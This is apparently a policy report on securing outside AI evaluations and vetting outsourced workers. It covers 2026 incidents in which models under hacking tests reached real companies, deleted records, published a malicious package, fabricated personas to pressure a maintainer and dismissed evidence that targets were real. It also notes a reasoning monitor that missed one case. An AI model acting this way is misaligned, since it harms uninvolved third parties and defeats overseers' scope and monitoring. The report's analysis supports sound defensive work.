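Developers have good reason to fear leaks, because outsiders who test safeguards learn how to defeat them. The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports third-party assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developers. Developers also point out that their staff have to supervise the assessments, often in the busiest weeks before a release.

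There is little evidence to support the worry that evaluators will leak what they are given. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily involve evaluators. The closest example is the leak of LLaMA after Meta sent researchers the weights. That leak is a strong reason not to let evaluators download weights, but it is little evidence about the risk of access through an API. Failures in Irregular's and the UK institute's test environments in 2026 raise a more direct concern.

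Evaluators reply that short, shallow tests can give false reassurance. Black-box testing covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts and has proved unreliable at finding back doors. A developer can also truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model without mentioning that they had only four days to do it. When the developer also controls what evaluators publish, readers cannot tell whether a favourable report is complete.

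Security is a convincing reason to restrict testers' access to weights and training methods, but a weak reason to limit how long they have access, since a fourth week with the same accounts exposes little that the first did not. Hurel and colleagues mention the slow accumulation of information as a risk of long access, though limits on requests should contain it. Twenty business days of access may still delay a release, which developers should present as a commercial objection rather than a security one.

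When an evaluator publishes its findings, the developer should be able to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not change the conclusions. A fair clause would list what the developer may remove, give it a week or two to respond, and let the evaluator state that the developer has cut something.

### CAISI's agreements and government access

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

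NIST said that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement included no rules on data retention or publication. Involving other agencies brings in expertise on nuclear and biological weapons, but a developer may then not know everyone who handles its model.

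President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a second voluntary route. According to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. That is about the same as the EU Code's 20 business days, though earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

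The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this as placing a pre-release copy in government hands, though "access" could also mean accounts on the developer's own servers. The difference matters because an agency with accounts can leak what it learns but has no copy of the model to lose. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* says the order makes access subject to "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements, but companies and the public need the detailed framework to know what those requirements are.

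The White House finalised that framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models. Britain and the United States both belong to the ten-member network whose best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

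Government testers go through checks that a private evaluator may not require of its staff. Anyone who runs the classified American tests needs a security clearance, which involves an investigation of their finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. In its job advertisements, the UK institute has required a basic government check and strongly preferred people eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. US law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation.

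A developer should ask a government tester the same questions about storage, accounts and deletion that it asks a private one. Security clearances reduce the chance of hiring a spy, but they don't protect against badly configured servers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and even the FBI has lost personnel files because of a missed patch.

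### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They made the commitment in September's White House accord, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The summary of its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes an instruction to "police yourselves".

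On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the companies. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no date by which to finish. The committees could easily hold their reviews before the audits are complete.

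An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor also checks whether the company does what it claims, which can mean reading incident records, interviewing staff and examining who has access to what. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies, and that proper audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. Someone who steals an auditor's files might learn in detail where the model weights are kept and how the company protects them, even if the files don't include the weights.

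Few firms have both the technical knowledge and the security for this work, so some may audit several of the six companies and become as attractive a target as Mercor was. Each company should assess its auditor's security before handing over any documents, but there is little time to do so before 31 December. The companies could meet the deadline by signing a contract, then withhold sensitive access until the assessment is complete.

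## The 2026 incidents in outside testing environments

Between January and July 2026, AI models under test at the security firm Irregular broke into the systems of real companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, measures how well unreleased models can hack. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and models from all four were involved. An error in the test environment, which nobody noticed for months, caused the break-ins.

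### How the models reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Developers switch off the classifiers that would normally block hacking, as they do in other tests of a model's limits. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection, so a model that looked beyond the simulated network could find real targets.

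In one exercise, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, which turned out to match a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from August 2026, says that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation but that a handful of models targeted the real website. The site had weak security, and most leading models could break into it easily.

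Anthropic has published the most detail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
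- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the library's own security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in.
- In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

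In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting material for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

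The other developers have said less. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Meta's unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database and that Google's Gemini reached systems at three companies.

### Who found out, and when

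Anthropic's discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic started rereading its own transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one it could not reach.

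| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January; others from April | Its own review, 23–24 July and August | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular, late July | By 6 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

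The late-July dates for Meta and Google come from Irregular, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She writes that Irregular told all four developers, but Anthropic says it was the one that notified Irregular.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and nor had Irregular, although each of Anthropic's seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If Anthropic had not reread old logs, the connection might have stayed open much longer.

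Public disclosure took seven weeks because each company made its own announcement. Irregular waited until 14 August and said it had timed its statement to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but later in the statement it referred more cautiously to "some of the relevant parties". Google did not comment for another five weeks. A week before releasing its statement, Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

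A vendor has good reason to let clients speak for themselves, since they pay partly for confidentiality, but doing so in this case kept outsiders from seeing how far the fault had spread. It is unclear why Google took the longest.

### Where the accounts differ

Irregular says the disclosures all concern one issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection is more likely to be the common cause than the matching name. The name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but it doesn't explain the package that Mythos 5 published, and it probably doesn't explain how Gemini got into three companies.

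The companies also describe the error differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which suggests that the two understood the setup differently. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured, that the company fixed this the same day, and that time had been short. Irregular also says that some tests need internet access to be realistic. If it ran open and sealed environments side by side, it could easily have confused them.

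Irregular says its instructions gave the model the target's name and internal addresses, while Anthropic says none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can identify a target without ruling out other systems.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three explanations of the name match in Irregular's statement: human oversight, a domain that few people knew, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Woodward objects that Irregular's remedy, continuously rechecking names, would directly address only the last of these. A second check might also catch a name that the first one missed, however. His complaint that outsiders cannot verify anything in the statement is harder to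 answer, because Irregular gave no count of incidents and no dates for its fixes.

### One supplier's error

These accounts contain no evidence that anyone at Irregular acted in bad faith, so vetting its staff more closely would not have helped. The cause was a mistake, made worse because several developers relied on the same supplier, which is also what made Mercor an attractive target. The mistake affected four competing developers, and none of them could see that the others had the same problem.

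A basic check, trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before testing began, would have shown that the environment was not sealed. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating the internet paths would have helped reveal the problem, and that both companies could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Each company apparently relied on the other to have set the boundary correctly.

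Deadlines probably contributed. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, presumably in large part because of developers' release schedules. Besides harming the science, short tests weaken security because they leave the tester less time to check its own equipment.

Irregular also argues that monitoring is difficult, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This does make it hard for software to distinguish the attacks a test calls for from those it doesn't. But in an environment that should have no internet access, any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do, so an alarm can detect it without classifying the attack.

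These incidents harmed companies that had no contract with Irregular or the developers and had never agreed to take part, whereas most breaches through vendors harm the client or its users. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of customers' systems, but that assurance did not cover these companies.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

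In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, with counts and model names that Irregular's statement lacked.

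The prompt listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the model to believe the task had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some models did so even when they had everything needed to solve the task properly.

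Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Some models found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the true difference could be smaller.

### Supplier failure or model behaviour

Constantin contrasts two readings of the Irregular incidents. Either four developers independently lost control of their models, which would make the problem what the models can do, or one test environment had the wrong settings, which would make it how developers manage a supplier. She favours the second reading. Anthropic did too in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends).

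The supplier's error was necessary for the incidents to happen. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. The prompts also gave the models false information. A model told that it has no internet access has some reason to think that a website it finds is part of the exercise.

But the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

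| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated, despite strong evidence against this | Continued |
| Internal research model | First that the internet was a replica, later that it was real | Stopped |

These were different exercises, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Anthropic later reran the models from points in the original transcripts, after changing the evidence available to them. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of scope would have helped. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that the target was real grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run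 may have been luck.

In September, Anthropic partly withdrew its first reading. It said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed, and it now sees biased reasoning and recklessness in their behaviour. This revision deserves some weight because it is against Anthropic's commercial interest. Irregular, by contrast, said in August that the name-match incident showed nothing notable about any particular model.

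Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

The UK incident is the best evidence that Irregular was not solely at fault, because Mythos 5 behaved similarly at a different organisation, which had not told the model that it had no internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar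 but less pronounced results in other developers' models. Anthropic later assessed the behaviour in the UK incident as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

The supplier's error let the models reach real companies, though much of what they did there was due to their own behaviour. For anyone managing a testing vendor, the supplier's error is the more urgent problem because it is easier to fix. A developer can check a network connection in minutes, whereas Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause.

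Most of this evidence comes from organisations that were involved in the incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. By 20 October, METR had published Senate testimony on incidents with AI agents and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, but apparently not its findings on these incidents.

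### What developers and testers have changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to those rules. The company admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

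Every prompt should now state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants the boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. This is sensible because an instruction still applies if the environment is open by mistake, while a false claim gives the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

Defining a test's scope in writing is not enough by itself. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* that AISI found the model attacked software outside the scope of simulated tests.

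The default for isolation is now a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The tester should verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is safer, but it will make some tests less realistic.

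AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute has tightened its network controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

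Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors should therefore also watch network traffic, as Anthropic now asks of its partners.

Under Anthropic's rules, a run that goes out of scope should end at once and alert a person. Testers also have to confirm that each task is solvable, so that a model does not look elsewhere for an answer. The January incident suggests that the model should also have a way to give up. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also warns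 against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

Progress on notifying others of incidents is less clear. OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles outside tests, including stop conditions and notification. Irregular wants an agreed way to share transcripts after an incident and is preparing a white paper on safe testing, which had no publication date in early November. Anthropic's published rules set no deadline for telling other developers or the owners of affected systems.

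That omission is serious when several developers share a vendor. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July, but OpenAI did not hear from Irregular until 29 July, and other clients' models could have been running in the same open environment in the meantime. A vendor that discovers a fault in a shared environment should suspend the environment for everyone and tell every client the same day. It can do so without revealing whose model exposed the fault.

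## Vetting workers who are hired by someone else

Vetting checks who a person is and whether they are hiding something that makes them a risk. It could not have prevented a mistake like Irregular's. When a vendor hires a worker, it usually does the vetting too, and the developer may see only a statement that the worker passed.

### From application to daily work

The table follows a typical outsourced worker. It is an inference from how vendors hire, and some developers do part of this themselves.

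| Stage | Who usually does it | Who sees the result | What the developer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Vendor or subcontractor | Its recruiters | Someone confirmed the degree and past jobs |
| Identity check | Vendor, or a company it pays to compare a face with a document | Vendor | The document is genuine and belongs to the applicant |
| Background check | A screening company | Vendor | The search covered the right countries and years |
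| Assignment | Vendor's project manager | Vendor, and the developer if it asks for names | The person assigned is one who passed |
| Daily work | Vendor's supervisors | Vendor | The same person is still doing the work |

In the United States, a company needs a person's written permission before it buys a background report on them, and many countries limit which criminal records an employer may see.

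The last stage is the weakest, because most vendors have finished checking by then. One person can pass the checks and let another do the job, which is called substitution. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes how Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong did this at a Virginia technology company in 2023:

1. In January a man in Shenyang, China, sent the company a résumé in Vong's name. It claimed a degree and 16 years of experience in software, and Vong had neither.
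2. In March Vong had an online interview with the chief executive and showed his real driving licence and US passport.
3. The company hired him and assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software involved helps government agencies manage sensitive information about national defence.
4. The company gave Vong a laptop, and the FAA authorised a card that would let him into government buildings and systems.
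5. Vong installed remote-access software, and the man in China, who was probably North Korean, did the work until July.

The identity check was correct, since the passport was genuine and belonged to Vong. But a different man had apparently taken an earlier interview with a senior developer, according to *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025). Comparing the screenshots saved from each interview would have exposed the fraud before the company hired anyone. A call to the University of Hawaii, where the résumé said Vong had earned his degree, would probably have exposed it too.

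The arrangement ended when the company applied for a security clearance for Vong and the background check showed that he might have another job. The company fired him. Only after that did the chief executive show Vong's picture to the senior developer, who said this was not the man he had interviewed or the one who came to the daily meetings. Vong admitted getting jobs at 13 or more companies in the same way. Several of them had also contracted him out to government agencies, which relied on the companies to know who was doing the work.

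### Checks on different groups

Mercor uses an AI interview, a background check and monitoring software, which is extensive for freelance work. Workers at the end of a subcontracting chain, who earn cents per item, are much less likely to face similar checks and monitoring, because a commercial background check could cost more than they earn in several days.

Some well-paid projects have also had weak checks. The business magazine Inc. reported in June 2025 that unqualified contributors had flooded a Scale AI project for Google with poor answers in 2023 and 2024. A person who worked on the project said nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees clients asked for. Scale disputed the report and said it removed the poor answers before delivery. Even if Scale removed them, the contributors had already read the project's instructions.

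It is harder to generalize about how agency staff are vetted, because each agency decides what to check unless the client specifies it. Some agencies check very little, as one did in the sabotage case that Gardner and colleagues describe.

Large cloud companies have more formal procedures. Microsoft, for example, says it runs background checks on certain staff with access to customer data and repeats them every two years. Its digital escorts show that a company can follow a vetting rule without achieving much, because the escorts entered commands written by engineers who needed no clearance.

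To check how data-centre technicians were vetted, a customer can often read an outside auditor's report on whether the cloud provider or landlord screened a sample of its new staff. The report is useful evidence about that company's own employees, but it may not cover the field engineer whom a server manufacturer sends at short notice or the subcontractor who repairs the cooling.

Government evaluators probably face the strictest checks, because some of them need a security clearance. Private evaluators decide for themselves whom to check and how. A developer can meet everyone on a six-person evaluation team, but not several hundred annotators in a chat channel.

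### Rented and borrowed accounts

Annotators have reason to use accounts that are not their own, both because their work is insecure and because platforms often pay different rates in different countries. In a 2023 feature for New York magazine and The Verge, the journalist Josh Dzieza described a Kenyan annotator who, after his account was suspended, ran accounts in several countries and worked wherever the pay was best.

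The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko was sentenced to five years in prison for selling stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get remote jobs at 40 US companies. His website let customers buy or rent them for use on freelance platforms, and he managed as many as 871 identities. Those platforms were for general IT work, but the same method would work on an annotation platform that checks identity only at sign-up.

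*Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued by several governments, describes how North Korean workers get jobs through online platforms. Someone in a third country supplies a picture of an identity document, and the worker uses it to register an account and then does the jobs. The alert's warning signs include several accounts that share one document, a payment account in another name, and unnaturally long working hours. The platform can see all of these signs, but a developer that receives finished tasks under a username may see none of them.

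Most people who rent an account probably just want the wages, but they make the vendor's records unreliable, and a ban does not stop them from finding another account. A vendor could look for them by making unannounced video calls to a random sample of workers and comparing each face with the one it recorded at hiring. If 5% of accounts were rented, 60 calls would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one renter. Someone who refuses a call might be shy or might be hiding a rented account, so the vendor would have to follow up.

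### North Korean remote workers

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. The government takes an estimated 85–90% of what they earn. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury estimate that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024.

Many of the schemes use "laptop farms". An employer sends a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected. The worker controls it from abroad, through software or a small device that relays the keyboard and screen, so the worker appears to be in the United States.

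The table lists the largest cases, which give some idea of the scale. It draws on the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, a November 2025 Justice Department announcement, the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, and Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026).

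| Case | Companies | Identities | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 309 in the US, two abroad | 68 stolen | $17 million |
| Five guilty pleas, November 2025 | More than 136 | More than 18 compromised | More than $2.2 million |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, sentenced in April 2026 | More than 100 | At least 80 stolen | More than $5 million |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 | More than 70 | More than 25 victims | About $3 million |

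The last row is an allegation, and adding the rows could count some companies twice. When the Justice Department announced the Ohio charges, it also disclosed that agents had searched more than 40 Texas homes and seized about 187 computers. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped with the operation, expects it to have only a limited effect. The workers have already adapted by spreading their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each.

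#### AI work among the targets

At least two of the targets worked on AI for military use. In the Wang case, an overseas worker accessed a laptop belonging to a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, the worker took technical data, some of it covered by US arms-export rules.

The second case involved John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor's employee with a top secret clearance, who pleaded guilty in October 2026 to letting others apply for jobs as him. Kapko (2026) reports in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* that they sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers. One offer was for a generative AI project for part of the US military. During a video call to verify work eligibility, the hiring company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance.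 It dismissed the impostor, who had completed 32 hours of paid onboarding but had not yet worked on the military contract.

As far as the public descriptions show, neither case involved a leading developer of large models. However, prosecutors have not named most of the victims, who could include such a developer or one of its vendors.

North Korean workers can expose a client's secrets even when they mainly want wages. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that they "almost always exfiltrate data", since most have to record their screens to account for their day. On an annotation project, the recording would contain the instructions, the rubrics and any answers from a pre-release model. Some workers also pass the job to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, which lets more strangers see the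 material.

### Why agencies and remote contracts help

In July 2025 the FBI warned that companies that outsource IT work are more vulnerable because they are less directly involved in hiring, and it called contract work a common way for North Koreans to get jobs. An agency usually earns money when it fills a post and loses time when it rejects someone, while the client suffers most of the harm from a bad hire. The agency therefore has less reason to vet carefully, especially when the client wants dozens of people within a week.

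In July 2026, an FBI official said that agents had found a North Korean working remotely for the US federal government. 설 (2026), in *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력*, reports an American news outlet's view that the worker was possibly a contractor, because the government extensively checks people it hires directly.

Sometimes the agency is part of the fraud. Erick Ntekereze Prince's company, Taggcar, contracted to supply "certified" IT workers to American firms, though he knew the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities. He received an 18-month sentence, according to the Justice Department. The Wangs set up three companies with websites and bank accounts but no employees or operations. These companies might have passed a check that covered only business registration and a bank account.

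Remote work removes the easiest check, seeing the same person every day. The FBI's 2025 advice included sending laptops only to the address on a worker's identity document, but Kurrle received the laptops at his own house. The FBI also recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting. Two of the men who pleaded guilty that November had already taken drug tests on behalf of overseas workers, and by October 2026 the FBI was warning that Americans were giving fingerprints for them too. These tests are only useful if someone checks that the person who took them is the person who later does the work.

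The FBI now recommends "identity in depth", which means checking identity throughout a job and combining signs that are weak on their own. Frequent changes of bank account are usually harmless, but they are more suspicious alongside remote-control software and a face that doesn't match. When staff are outsourced, the vendor sees some of these signs and the developer sees others. CrowdStrike found workers disguising the same video device as a webcam in several jobs, a pattern that a single employer would struggle to notice.

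Strict checks also flag honest people. Suppose three of 3,000 applicants are impostors, and a check flags 90% of impostors but also 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 63 people, about 60 of them honest. The FBI is right to insist on a proper review before anyone rejects a flagged applicant. Filtering by name would be worse, since it would mostly hurt qualified applicants and could harm victims of identity theft.

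### What happens with 3,000 people

Even good vetting leaves some risk in each person, and the risk adds up. Suppose that 3,000 outside workers have access, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The numbers are only illustrative. The chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 95%.

If better vetting halves each person's risk, the chance is still about 78%. To bring it down to 10%, vetting would have to make each person about 28 times less likely to misuse access, which seems well beyond what a background check can do.

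Halving the risk still helps, because it cuts the expected number of cases from three a year to one and a half. But a developer with this many outsiders should assume that somebody will misuse access and limit what that person can take. If only 100 of the 3,000 can reach the most valuable material, the chance that at least one of them misuses access in a given year is about 9.5%, or 4.9% with the better vetting. The developer could also afford to vet 100 people much more thoroughly. For everyone else, giving each worker one project's files instead of a folder with 30 projects would reduce the damage from each case.

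The calculation assumes that one person's misconduct makes nobody else's more likely, which is false for organised schemes. In a June 2025 announcement, the Justice Department alleged that a Serbian cryptocurrency company hired a North Korean worker on the recommendation of another North Korean already working there. One vendor's careless identity check could also admit several impostors, and a pay cut could anger everyone at once.

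In the extreme case, the 3,000 people work for 30 vendors with 100 workers each, and at any vendor either everyone misuses access or nobody does. Each person's risk is still 0.1%, and the expected number of people who misuse access is still three a year. The chance of any misuse falls to about 3%, but when it happens, 100 people are involved. Real workforces are somewhere between this case and fully independent risks, so 95% may be too high, while the worst year could be far worse than the simple calculation suggests. That is a reason to limit the combined access of each vendor's staff as well as the access of each worker.

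Applicants can also choose where to apply. Kurrle's associates made 88 attempts and needed only a few to succeed. An impostor rejected by a careful vendor can try a careless one, and if both vendors work for the same developer on similar material, the first vendor's strict checks do little to protect the developer.

### What vetting can and cannot find

Vetting can find problems that already exist at the time of the check, such as a false identity, an invented degree, an undisclosed second job, or a criminal record. For example, the government contractor Opexus hired two brothers who had hacking convictions. The check has to cover the right place and period, and someone has to act on the results. If an applicant uses a stolen identity, a clean report describes the identity's real owner rather than the applicant.

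A background check cannot predict that a worker will later take a bribe, as Coinbase's support agents did, or stop someone from stealing an honest worker's password. Repeating the check every year or two could reveal a new conviction, though probably not a secret payment. Kurrle still let strangers use his name after going through the investigation for a top secret clearance, which is far more thorough than any check a vendor is likely to buy.

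## How outside access is scoped, monitored and revoked

Some risky people will pass vetting, so a developer also has to limit what each outsider can reach, watch how they use it and end their access on time.

### From a sponsor's request to removal

Suppose a vendor supplies an engineer for three months to write coding tasks for a new model. In a well-run system, her access would go through these stages:

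1. An employee of the developer sponsors her. The sponsor explains why she needs access and is responsible for it until it ends.
2. She gets an account in her own name, not a shared login such as "vendor-team-3", and a hardware key that she must plug in to log in.
3. She works in a separate environment, such as a remote desktop on the developer's servers. The files stay there, and the environment has no route to the developer's main network.
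4. She can open the folder for her project and send prompts to one model. The system refuses everything else unless somebody grants it.
5. Her account expires on the last day of the contract unless her sponsor renews it.
6. The developer logs what she does and compares it with what the job requires.
7. When she leaves, the developer closes the account, ends any open sessions, cancels her keys and badge, and deals with any copies she has made.

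The expiry date gives the most protection for the least effort, because it closes the account even if everybody forgets about the engineer. But it may lock her out in the middle of a task if the contract runs late, so the system should warn her and her sponsor a week ahead.

Sponsorship can easily go wrong, for example when a busy manager sponsors 60 people he has never met and renews all their access with one click, or when a sponsor leaves the company. A developer can limit how many people each employee sponsors, and suspend accounts whose sponsor has left until another employee takes over.

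Monitoring works best when it checks an account's activity against simple facts. A login after the vendor's end date is suspicious whatever the person does next, and so is an account that is used from two countries at once or suddenly opens a project it has never touched. Software has much more trouble detecting someone who misuses files their job requires them to open.

### One login and a shared repository

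A named account with an expiry date can still give its holder too much access. In November 2026 AsiaOne carried a report, based on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company had kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). Anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-hosting service.

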